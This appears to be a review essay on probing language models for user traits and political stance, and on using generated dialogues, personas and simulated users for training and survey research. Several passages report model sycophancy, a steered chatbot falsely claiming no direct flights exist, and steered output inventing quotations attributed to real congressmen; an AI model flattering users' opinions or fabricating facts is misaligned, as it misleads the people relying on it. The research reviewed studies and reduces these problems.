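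In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show chatbot users what the model had inferred about them. They trained probes on Llama-2-Chat 13B for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They knew of no suitable collection of real conversations with these labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations between a user and an assistant. For a male user, for example, they told the model that the user was male, asked for a conversation that reflected his gender and left the topic open.

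To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 guess the traits from the conversations. It correctly identified the assigned age group in 88% of cases, gender in 93% and socioeconomic status in 95%. The researchers gave no figure for education because GPT-4 could not determine it unless the conversation stated it outright. They also dropped a non-binary category, partly because the generated conversations confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

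For their main probes, Chen and colleagues added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to each conversation and recorded the activations at the sentence's last token. These probes' accuracy on held-out conversations ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message and used these for steering. In one test, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers steered it towards representing the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

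They concluded that the model internally represents its user. The probes' accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes were detecting more than the raw text.

They also tried the system on 19 real users. After six turns, the probes' average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78%, well below their accuracy on generated users. All 19 participants had a college degree, 11 were women, and at least 17 were aged 18 to 64, so guessing that everyone was a college-educated woman in that age group would have averaged at least 82% accuracy across the three attributes. The probes did much better than random guessing, which would score about 36%, but the test can't show how well they distinguished one participant from another.

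### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg reanalysed Chen and colleagues' generated conversations. Garg tested how well a classifier could predict the same traits without a language model, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The table compares its accuracy with that of the published probes.

| Trait | Main probe | Steering probe | Wording, whole conversation | Wording, user's messages only |
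|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Wording alone predicted the traits about as well as the probes did. Each main probe's accuracy was within the 95% confidence interval for accuracy from wording alone, and every steering probe scored below the wording classifier that had the whole conversation. Accuracy rose with layer depth, but the best layers only matched word counts, so the rise is weak evidence that the model goes beyond the text.

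Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input can reach, here the wording. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The difference between them is the headroom, which is the only range in which a probe can show that the model has added something. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

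share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe's accuracy is 0.95, the floor is 0.94 and the ceiling is 1.00, this gives (0.95 − 0.94) / (1.00 − 0.94), or about 17%. Despite its high accuracy, the probe has recovered only about a sixth of what the wording left unexplained.

The share of headroom recovered is very unstable when the floor is this high. With the same probe, it would be 29% if the floor were 0.93 and −25% if the floor were 0.96. Garg's floors are uncertain by at least a point or so in each direction, so comparing the raw scores is safer. A better wording classifier could also raise the floor, which would lower the share. Garg assumed a ceiling of 1.00 because nobody knows the best possible accuracy for these conversations, and this may understate a positive share.

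Some of the wording cues may be habits of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the wording classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy was 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Garg attributes the drop partly to each model's style. That seems right for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested only on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 0.93 and 0.97. But that classifier scored only 0.77 for gender, so gender was harder to read from Llama-2-Chat's conversations whichever model supplied the training examples.

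None of this shows that the model lacks a representation of its user, and Garg leaves the question open. The models that generated the dialogues were prompted to make the trait visible, so any good method of analysing the text would detect it, whether it used word counts or a language model. A better test would use conversations in which the trait follows from something that word counts can't easily capture, such as a user mentioning which film was in cinemas when they left school.

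Wording doesn't explain every probe's accuracy. Garg also examined probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations from Spanish were 97% accurate. A wording classifier with the same training did no better than chance, at 49%, because the change of topic between training and testing made the wording cues useless. The probes therefore closed about 94% of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and 100%.

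Chen and colleagues also steered the chatbot towards contrasting users, such as an older adult and an adolescent, and had GPT-4 match each answer to the user it suited better. GPT-4 was right on 93% to 100% of the questions with the steering probes, depending on the trait, and on 80% to 93% with the main probes. The steering probes worked better here despite being less accurate, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses. These results show that the directions affect what the chatbot writes, which the accuracy figures cannot show. But the directions might represent ways of talking that are common among older or younger people, rather than who the user is.

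A probe for stance would face the same problem. Elbouanani's annotators could nearly always tell the intended stance of a generated argument, and a classifier that counts words could probably do almost as well. If so, a probe trained on those arguments would have very little room to outperform that classifier.

### Political perspective

For *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three small open models to produce a statement by each of the 552 people they counted in the US Congress of 2019 to 2021, a count that includes the president. They recorded the activations just before each statement began and used probes to predict the person's DW-NOMINATE score from them. These labels came from outside the model. Political scientists calculate the scores from voting records, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most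 conservative).

They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a small component that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads. On lawmakers left out of training, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86 with the real scores, depending on the model. With so many heads, some might predict any set of labels by luck, so the researchers also shuffled the scores, and the correlation fell to about 0.15.

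Party accounts for so much of a lawmaker's score that a probe that recovered only party could roughly match the published rank correlations. Suppose the two parties were equal in size and every Republican scored to the right of every Democrat, which is a fair approximation of a recent Congress. Such a probe would then reach a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87. The published figures are therefore not evidence that the model separates moderates from radicals within a party.

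Kim and colleagues were more concerned that the models had memorised the scores. To test this, they applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts for statements by 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with politically balanced panels' ratings of the outlets' slant. This is stronger evidence of a general left–right direction, because the probes were not trained on outlets and outlets do not fall into two official parties. The correlation could still come from what the models had read about each outlet's reputation.

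The probes also tracked changes in viewpoint within a text. In one essay on abortion, the reading moved to the liberal side where the text described a woman's right to decide and to the conservative side where it described abortion as ending a human life. Such a probe seems to follow whichever view the model is expressing at that moment. This could help track a dialogue turn by turn, but it also means that a reading is only weak evidence of any opinion of the model's own. Kim and colleagues present these readings as illustrations and leave systematic testing to later work.

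Another way to avoid generated text is to train the probe on what politicians have written. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled by party, to probe the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the chosen layer, the probe's AUC was 0.945, meaning that it correctly ranks a random pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, 94.5% of the time. When Tam instead asked the model to name the party behind a tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two measures are not directly comparable, and many tweets, such as holiday greetings, have no partisan content.

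Pushing the activations along this direction changed how the model completed 150 sentences on disputed subjects. Pushed one way, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective", and pushed the other way, that it would be "a nightmare for taxpayers". The second completion also attributed an invented quotation to a real Republican congressman. Steering towards either side produced many such quotations, usually attributed to people on that side.

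Real tweets make the labels more trustworthy, but much of the probe's score could still come from wording. Members of Congress use party slogans and name their opponents, so a classifier that only counted words might also separate the parties well. Tam compared the probe with the model's own guesses but not with a word-counting classifier. Only the steering results show that the direction affects what the model writes.

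Style caused a clear error in a second paper, Tam's *The Neutral Mask* (2026). The paper compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model tended to continue in a partisan voice, while the post-trained model listed arguments from both sides. Yet nearly all the post-trained model's scores were slightly Republican on the partisan scale from the first paper.

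Tam broke the scores down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. About two thirds of the average score was a constant that reflected where congressional tweets lie on the scale. Features in the prompts' activations contributed another quarter, mostly through a single feature for formal writing with numbered points and cited sources. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that activated this feature most. A balanced answer could therefore score as Republican because of its format. In a generated dialogue, a speaker who argues in numbered points might appear to move to the right without changing position.

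The same paper may help explain why post-trained models write such mild opponents. The post-trained model's scores covered less than a quarter of the base model's range, but the model still had the partisan direction, and the first paper had shown that the direction still worked for steering. A model that writes a mild opponent may therefore be able to write a much firmer one. The comparison between the two versions is approximate because Tam had fitted the direction only to the post-trained model's activations.

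Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left–right scale can also confuse separate political concepts, and they probe several dimensions instead. The hospice nurse from Ohio, who usually votes for Democrats and goes to Mass every week, might land near the middle of a left–right scale. That reading would hide firm views on welfare and euthanasia that fall on opposite sides of it.

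### When a speaker gives way

Applying a probe trained on generated dialogues to human ones can reveal a difference between the two. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) had GPT-4o write conversations in which one speaker tries to persuade another, about 100 for each label. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B to identify whether the attempt succeeded, the listener's personality and the kind of appeal the persuader made (logic, emotion or credibility).

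The researchers tested the probes on two existing collections of conversations. In DailyPersuasion, both speakers are GPT-4 agents and a conversation usually has ten turns. In PersuasionForGood, one person tries to get another to give to charity, and a conversation averages 20 turns. After each turn, the probe predicted the outcome from the conversation so far.

In the generated conversations, the probe did poorly until the last one or two turns and then became almost perfect. In the human conversations, it did best around the middle, on the listener's turns 8, 10 and 12, and became less accurate after that. The transcripts suggest this is because people tended to say halfway through whether they would donate, and then discussed how to pay and said goodbye, while GPT-4's listeners stayed sceptical until the end and then announced a decision. In one human conversation, the listener turned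 the request down, but at "Have a nice day!" the probe's estimate of the chance that persuasion had succeeded rose again.

When the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B directly, its accuracy peaked at nearly the same turns as the probe's, so the difference in timing comes from the conversations and not from the probe. A researcher looking for when a simulated opponent of euthanasia concedes may find it in the last line, because the generating model tends to resolve conversations there.

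The comparison has two problems. First, the collections differ in purpose and length as well as in who is speaking, and a human conversation that stopped at the decision would also have its most informative turn at the end. Second, both collections contained few failed attempts at persuasion, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write more. Some of the unpersuaded examples in the human test were therefore generated, and the probe may have gained some of its accuracy by distinguishing generated from human text.

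The other probes gave weaker results. No method was consistently best at predicting personality, and in one conversation the agreeableness reading dropped sharply when the listener asked a clarifying question. GPT-4's labels for the kind of appeal agreed only modestly with a human annotator's (Cohen's kappa of 0.33), so the researchers had no reliable standard for testing that probe and used a model's judgments as the reference instead.

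### Political personas and partisan writing

Probing assumes that a concept has the same direction in every context. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee tested in *Persona Perspectives* (November 2026) whether a political persona changes how a model's concepts relate to one another. They told eight open models to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or as "an American conservative Republican", and compared the results with those from prompts without a political persona.

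They defined 33 axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. They found the good–bad axis under one persona by recording the activations for ten pairs of opposite words and averaging the differences. They then measured how closely each pair of axes aligned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the alignment of "liberal" with "good" was 0.39 under the liberal persona, −0.47 under the conservative one and close to zero with no system prompt. The collective–individual, soft–hard and feminine–masculine axes also changed considerably.

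To see whether these changes match real political language, Kozlowski and colleagues collected about 69 million words each of liberal and conservative text from partisan news, podcasts and campaign emails. They trained word2vec, an older method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it, separately on the two collections. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the conservative alignment from the liberal one, both in the texts and in the language models. The differences in the texts had an average correlation of 0.64 with those in the eight models. The models' differences correlated with one another at 0.84.

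This is good evidence that a short persona prompt does more than add partisan phrases to the output, and that the internal changes resemble differences between real bodies of text. A correlation of 0.64 means the two patterns share about 41% of their variance. Some of the correlation may simply reflect each side's approval of itself, because the liberal–conservative axis changed by far the most and is part of 32 of the 528 pairs.

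The study also shows that probes may not transfer between contexts. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability on uncontroversial statements with no persona in the prompt. Under the political personas, the probes remained accurate on most ordinary statements, but on disputed ones the same probe could give opposite readings depending on the persona. For moral choices that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of being acceptable ranged across probe types from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. A researcher who trains a stance probe on plain essays therefore has to retest it before using it on a dialogue between personas.

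The result provides more limited support for using personas as stand-ins. It suggests that a persona can select the right part of what a model has learned, which is one of the premises behind silicon sampling. But the comparison texts came from journalists, podcast hosts and campaign staff, who write about politics for a living and mostly stick to their side's positions. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans are less consistent, and many never write about politics. The method also produces only one pattern for each side, so it can't show whether a model captures disagreement within a party. If a model's concepts all shift together to fit a party, its personas might even have overly consistent opinions. Kozlowski and colleagues did not test this possibility, but Barrie and Cerina found such consistency in survey answers.

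Some researchers nevertheless take probing results as grounds for simulating people. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), which reconstructs voting behaviour from demographic profiles, describes the discovery of linear political directions as the earlier finding most relevant to its approach. It treats this and other work on political bias as evidence that models map demographic details to "plausible beliefs and choices". The paper then checks the mapping against elections, and only a check of that kind can show whether the plausible choices are accurate. A clear political direction can't show this, because a model can separate the parties perfectly and still be wrong about what their members think. The exaggerated gap between the parties that Shor and colleagues found would, if anything, make the parties easier to separate with a probe.

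## Generated dialogues used as training data

Developers also train other models on generated dialogues, comments and preferences. These models may learn to label the stance of a text, to answer users, or to write as a user would. Training text has to contain the cues the model needs to learn, so it can be useful without representing people accurately. A stand-in must also match the range of people's views, how common each view is and the reasoning behind it.

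Suppose a classifier has to tell opponents of legal euthanasia from supporters. When a comment contains an argument A, the odds that an opponent wrote it change by the ratio

P(A | opponent) / P(A | supporter)

Suppose 10% of real opponents and 2% of real supporters mention a doctor's duty to preserve life, while 50% of generated opponents and 10% of generated supporters do. Opponents are five times as likely as supporters to mention it in both sets, so the classifier can learn the right weight for that argument. But anyone who took the generated comments as a sample of opinion would think the argument was five times as common as it is.

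### Stance classifiers

Wagner, Ziegele and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection*, trained classifiers to tell whether a comment was for or against a political proposal. They used the German part of X-Stance, a collection that contains 48,600 comments by Swiss election candidates on policy questions. Their baseline was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they had trained on real comments about other questions. They then chose ten new questions and adapted a separate copy of the classifier to each one:

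1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote up to 1,000 comments on the question in the first person. Half the prompts described a forum user who was in favour, and half described one who was "not in favor".
2. Another program translated the comments into German, and each comment took its label from its prompt.
3. The researchers trained the classifier further on these comments and tested it on real ones.

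They also used the generated comments to decide which real comments a person should label, an approach called active learning. For each unlabelled real comment, the program finds the k most similar generated comments and counts how many of them are in favour (s). It then calculates

ambiguity score = |s − k/2|

and sends the comments with the lowest scores to a person. With 1,000 generated comments, the researchers set k to 500. A real comment with 260 supporters among its neighbours scores 10 and is worth labelling, while one with 490 scores 240 and can be skipped.

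The table shows the average F1 score on the ten questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Extra training data for each question | F1 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.693 |
| 1,000 generated comments about a different question | 0.694 |
| 1,000 generated comments about the question | 0.723 |
| Half of the real comments, chosen by ambiguity | 0.712 |
| Generated comments and half of the real ones, chosen by ambiguity | 0.753 |
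| Generated comments and half of the real ones, chosen at random | 0.754 |

The generated comments helped only when they were about the right question, so the classifier learned from their content and did not benefit only from more training. They raised the score slightly more than labelling half of the real comments did (about 90 comments on average). Combining the generated comments with the real labels worked better than using either alone, and better than labelling every real comment without generated ones.

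The evidence for the selection method is weaker. With 1,000 generated comments, choosing real comments at random for people to label worked at least as well, whatever share they labelled. *SQBC* (Wagner, Behrendt and colleagues, 2024), a shorter paper, had reported that selection beat random choice on five questions and that using about 20% of the labels sometimes worked better than using all of them. The longer study had only about 120 test comments per question, so small differences between methods mean little.

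Mistral-7B did much worse when it classified the comments directly, with an F1 of 0.419. Newer models label stance far better, so the case for a small classifier now depends more on its low cost and consistent output.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that the generated comments align well with the real ones because the classifier represents the two in similar ways. But they had trained that classifier to separate supporters from opponents, so its representations would keep cues to stance and could lose much else. The generated comments were roughly four to eight times as long as the real ones and contained almost no emotional language. One candidate, asked whether migrants' residence permits should depend on integration agreements, wrote only that they still had to study the agreements. Mistral-7B wrote whole paragraphs that took a side and gave balanced reasons for it. Half of the generated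 comments on every question were in favour by design, but the real share was 74% on one question and 27% on another.

These comments were good training data but would have been a poor sample of what Swiss candidates think or how they argue. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found a similar contrast in a much larger study of YouTube comments. They collected human comments on about 7,500 news, pop culture and technology videos from 2018 and 2019, before AI-written comments were common. They then had language models write comments on the same videos. In some versions one model wrote all the comments on a video, and in others up to about 15 models wrote them. Some versions also gave the models themes and tones that a program had found in the human comments.

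The researchers trained classifiers on each set of comments to recognise six emotions and neutral comments, then tested them all on human comments. The average F1 was 0.64 after training on human comments, between 0.62 and 0.64 after training on generated ones, and 0.66 after training on both. A single model given no suggested themes wrote the least varied comments, but the classifier trained on them scored 0.63.

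The human comments were more varied than every generated set in meaning, wording and tone. The models' comments also lost variety faster as the number per video grew, so a reader who saw only ten could easily miss the difference. A classifier can learn to recognize anger from a narrow set of angry comments, but that set doesn't show what people are angry about or how many people are angry.

Generated text does not always work this well. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested classifiers on real student feedback. Training only on generated feedback gave about 52% of the performance of training only on real feedback, while training on generated and then real feedback matched or slightly exceeded it. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), a review, describes an earlier comparison on ten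 tasks in which generated data fell further behind real data on the more subjective tasks. Stance on a disputed question is fairly subjective, so a good result on another task may not carry over. It may also matter that Wagner's classifiers had already learned from real comments on other questions, while the student-feedback classifiers trained only on generated feedback had seen no real examples.

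*Stance Detection in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that studies of training on generated text consistently report diminishing or even negative returns beyond some amount, which depends on the subject. One possible reason is that a classifier, like a probe, can learn patterns particular to the generating model. Developers try to remove such cues. For a system that detects polarised posts, *PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes filters that discard near-duplicates and posts that reveal their own label. A fifth of the generated posts came in pairs on the same topic, one polarised and one not, so that the classifier could not infer the label from the topic.

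### Assistants and their users' opinions

Generated users can also help developers find and reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to choose whichever answer the user would prefer. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had a model write descriptions of people with stated views, then placed these descriptions before opinion questions. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023), which reused these tests, describes one set that combined 17 political topics with 58 generated identities. Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic, and that training on human ratings did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. They used the generated users to test the models, not to train them.

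Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, used even more artificial users for training. They began with labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned each into a true or false claim, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. A template then supplied a user with a random name, age and university, who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The correct answer stayed the same whatever the user thought:

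P(correct answer | claim, user's opinion) = P(correct answer | claim)

The researchers removed claims that the model got wrong when the prompt included no user opinion. They reasoned that if a model can't identify a claim as true or false, it can't learn that the truth is independent of the user's view, and may learn to answer at random. They then trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on a mixture with five generated examples for every ordinary one. Training the smallest model took about 20 minutes on 64 chips.

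After this training, the models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on Perez's questions about politics, philosophy and language research, even though every question in the training examples had a correct answer. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956,446. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every wrong sum.

The generated users gave their name and degree before disputing whether a film review was positive, which hardly any real person would do. The training worked anyway, because the model only needed to learn that a user's opinion does not change the facts. We therefore cannot judge from its success whether the generated users resembled real ones. The tests also stated the user's opinion outright and asked for a multiple-choice answer, so they do not show how a trained assistant would treat a real person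 who explained over several messages why they opposed euthanasia.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) later tested models with real users. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explained ten American political topics and inferred participants' politics from their earlier interactions. Participants rated the inferences and how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Having this context often made the models more sycophantic. The study did not try to reduce sycophancy through training, but its ratings came from the people whose views the models may have mirrored. Generated users cannot provide such ratings.

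### Personas in place of human raters

Post-training often relies on people choosing the better of two answers. A common way to learn from these choices, Direct Preference Optimization, minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂))])

where y₁ is the chosen answer, y₂ is the rejected one, π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Each pair records only which answer won. If a researcher records the majority's choice, an answer that 51% of people prefer counts the same as one that 99% prefer.

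Raters disagree in ways that depend on their values. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) proposed using simulated people to represent these differences. They built 1,586 personas from American census records, added personality traits and values, and had GPT-4 fill in lifestyle details. They also took 3,868 questions, mostly controversial, that people had asked chatbots in an earlier study. GPT-4 answered each question without a persona, then rewrote the answer to suit one. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer. With 200 questions for each persona, this produced 317,200 pairs of answers.

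When GPT-4 played the personas and compared the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time. This is a check on consistency, because GPT-4 had also written both answers. The researchers then had 80 people each imitate one of 20 personas. GPT-4 agreed well with them, with most values of Cohen's kappa between 0.6 and 0.8. But the participants were not chosen for sharing the persona's background, so the agreement shows that people and GPT-4 have similar ideas of what such a person would like. Wang and colleagues found that models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to what the group's members wrote.

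In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared models with real raters more directly, although they did not test the PERSONA data itself. They used 43,402 ratings of how polite emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive Reddit comments were, along with each rater's gender, age, race and education. They compared each group's ratings with those of 23 open models, with and without a description of that group in the prompt.

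Without a persona in the prompt, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a persona moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. Only post-trained models, not base models, showed this pattern, so post-training may be a cause. A developer who uses personas to give minority groups more influence could therefore represent them less accurately than by using no persona.

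One Reddit commenter in the data hoped that courts would strike down laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated the comment, two rated it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one rated it very offensive. When Llama 70B was told to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on "very offensive". Four ratings are too few to describe women's opinions, but a preference dataset built from that persona would nearly always contain the same answer.

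Such ratings also cause problems when they are used to train another model. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) found that classifiers trained on personas' labels did worse on human labels. In one test on a dataset of abusive language, six of eight personas corresponded to none of the human raters. By contrast, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which trains an assistant on simulated interactions, is more cautious and treats age, occupation and similar facts as background, not as evidence of true preferences. However, *Whose Personae?* (2025) found that only 22 of 63 persona studies explicitly discussed how representative their personas were.

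Preferences generated without personas are good value for some kinds of training. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a human preference pair costs about $1.30 and a generated one between one and two cents. They trained three open models to be helpful and to summarise Reddit posts. With the same budget, generated pairs did at least as well as human ones, and most of the gains from generated pairs came within a few hundred dollars of spending. At $13,000, human pairs overtook the best result from generated pairs on helpfulness in two of the three models, but never on summarisation.

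A language model judged which trained model gave the better answers. It agreed with each of two human annotators 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. This is reasonable evidence for ordinary helpfulness, where most users want roughly the same thing. It is not evidence of what different people want from an answer about euthanasia, because the study did not separate raters by their views or test whether the trained models served raters with different views equally well.

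### Simulated users

Narrow training text may do little harm to a classifier, which only produces labels, but a model that learns to write from generated text can reproduce its narrowness. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that such training pulls text towards the most typical patterns, and that repeating it over several generations makes this worse. To avoid this, developers often train simulated users on real conversations. These models write the user's side of a dialogue, so developers can train or test an assistant without recruiting people.

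Early simulated users relied on prompts alone. For *LLM Roleplay*, Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych (2024) collected 200 conversations between 20 people and a chatbot about mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Four models then played users with the same backgrounds and goals, and readers often found it hard to tell which conversation was simulated. *PersonaFactory* (2026) reports that human raters distinguished real chat messages from generated ones with 55% accuracy, slightly better than chance. Passing such a test may be enough for training an assistant to handle ordinary requests, but a convincing message can still come from a kind of user who is rare in practice.

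In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) tested how much a simulated user depends on the conversations used to train it. They compared seven large collections, including logs from free chatbots, conversations people had chosen to share, and exchanges written by paid crowdworkers. After they removed obvious markers and hid the assistant's replies, a classifier identified the source of a conversation 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. Differences in topic and task explained only part of this, since accuracy fell by just 3 to 6 percentage points when they matched pairs of collections on topic, purpose, length and the way users followed up.

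Suh and Chang then trained a separate user model on each collection. To compare two user models, they gave both the same goals, taken from a third collection, and had them talk to the same assistant. A classifier trained on the resulting conversations identified the correct user model 62.9% to 91.5% of the time, depending on the pair, where chance was 50%. A second classifier, trained only on real conversations, was right 59.3% to 75.1% of the time. The generated conversations therefore contained recognisable traces of the original data.

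Training on human conversations makes a simulated user resemble the people in one collection, who may differ from users in general. Each user model was best at predicting new messages from its own source. The model trained on crowdworkers' messages predicted those very well but did worse than the others on all six remaining collections. Fine-tuning on human discussions, as in DEBATE, or on survey data raises the same concern, because it can only bring a model closer to the people who took part.

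The choice of training collection also changed how well assistants scored with the simulated users. Suh and Chang had these users bring 100 school mathematics problems to two assistants, revealing each problem over several short messages. Qwen2.5-14B solved 9.6% of the problems with users trained on one set of chatbot logs, 26.8% with users trained on publicly shared conversations, and 24.8% with users trained on ShareGPT, another collection of shared conversations. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as Qwen with the first set of users (10.0%) but clearly worse with the ShareGPT users (14.4%).

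Those problems had correct answers, so the researchers could see that the assistants' scores depended on the simulated user. A developer testing how an assistant discusses euthanasia has no correct answers to score against, and so can't detect the same dependence this way. Repeating the test with user models trained on different collections would show how much the result varies, but all of these models could still fail to represent people who never discuss the subject with a chatbot.

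## Using generated opinions together with human data

Checking whether a simulated opinion on euthanasia is accurate requires asking real people, and researchers disagree about how often to do so. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify five faults in simulation that they think researchers can fix. Simulated people are too alike, misrepresent some groups, try too hard to please, reach humanlike answers by non-human means, and may fail in untested settings. In one example, each player in a game names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

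Proposed remedies include prompts built from long interviews, fine-tuning on social science data, and asking the model to predict as an expert would instead of playing a persona. Park's interviews, the DEBATE fine-tuning and Gong's direct estimates roughly match these three remedies. All of them improved results, although the first two needed a lot of human data. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation for exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive.

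### Measurement and forecast

Recht's objection rests mainly on the difference between measurement and forecasting. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists and that someone can quantify, whereas a forecast predicts a quantity that does not exist yet. An election forecaster can use the president's approval rating, economic growth and incumbency without speaking to any voters. Recht calls language models excellent at prediction, and cites the economist Eva Vivalt's finding that they predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. But Recht sees no good reason to treat their answers as a measurement of public opinion.

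In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy, the center's head of methods, gives a more political reason for interviewing people. Leaders learn from polls what hardships people face and what they want the government to do. A leader who relies on a model's prediction instead may miss a hardship that the model doesn't account for.

Election forecasts can eventually be checked against the vote count, as Verasight's Senate forecasts were, but there is no such count for the share of Americans who find doctor-assisted death acceptable. The case for a survey's accuracy is that its results depend on what the people surveyed think. If many of them changed their minds next week, a new survey would give a different result. A model's answers would stay the same until someone retrained it or put the news into its prompt. A generated estimate can therefore be right today and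 later become wrong without any sign that it has.

Dimock (2026) explains in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that surveys measure attitudes well but predict turnout badly, because people tend to report what they hope to do.

As Recht acknowledges, the line between polls and model output is less sharp in practice. Pollsters can't get perfectly random samples and many people don't respond, so they adjust their results with predictive models. A published poll is therefore partly a model's output too, but its data come from the people it describes.

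Researchers can reasonably treat a generated survey as a forecast of what a real survey would find, and check it by running the real one. The dispute is then about how often they need to do so. The 2025 paper *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* takes a similar middle position, arguing that researchers should limit their claims to what simulations can reliably support because simulated agents tend to act like an "average persona".

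### Accurate predictions and wrong conclusions

Many researchers compare a model with people on some questions and then use it alone on others. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that this can fail even when the model's answers match people's on the tested questions, because those questions may have been in its training data. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found only one that had compared models with people on new scenarios.

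Small errors can also affect the thing under study. For example, a model might get overall support for euthanasia right but exaggerate the gap between the parties. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate still biased a regression result by about 30%. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Researchers could use generated answers alone only if they knew that the errors didn't affect the quantity of interest. Hullman and colleagues point out that anyone who could be confident of this would no longer need the simulation.

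### Correcting generated answers with interviews

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use predictions without trusting them. A researcher needs generated answers for a large number of people, N, and both a real and a generated answer for a smaller number, n. If X is a person's profile, f(X) the generated answer and Y the real one, the estimate of the average answer is

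estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X) − (1/n) Σ [f(X) − Y]

where the first sum runs over the N people and the second over the n people interviewed. The first part is an ordinary generated survey. The second is the model's average error, which the researcher measures in the interviews and subtracts.

Suppose a model predicts 80% support for legal euthanasia across 100,000 profiles. For 1,000 people who were interviewed, it predicts 78% support, but only 71% said they support it. The model overstates support by 7 points in this group, so the corrected estimate for the public is 73%. This is 2 points higher than the interview result because the model's predictions imply that the 1,000 people happened to include a slightly smaller share of supporters than the public does.

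How much weight that hint deserves depends on how good the predictions are. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight, λ:

estimate = mean of Y − λ × (mean of f for the n − mean of f for the N)

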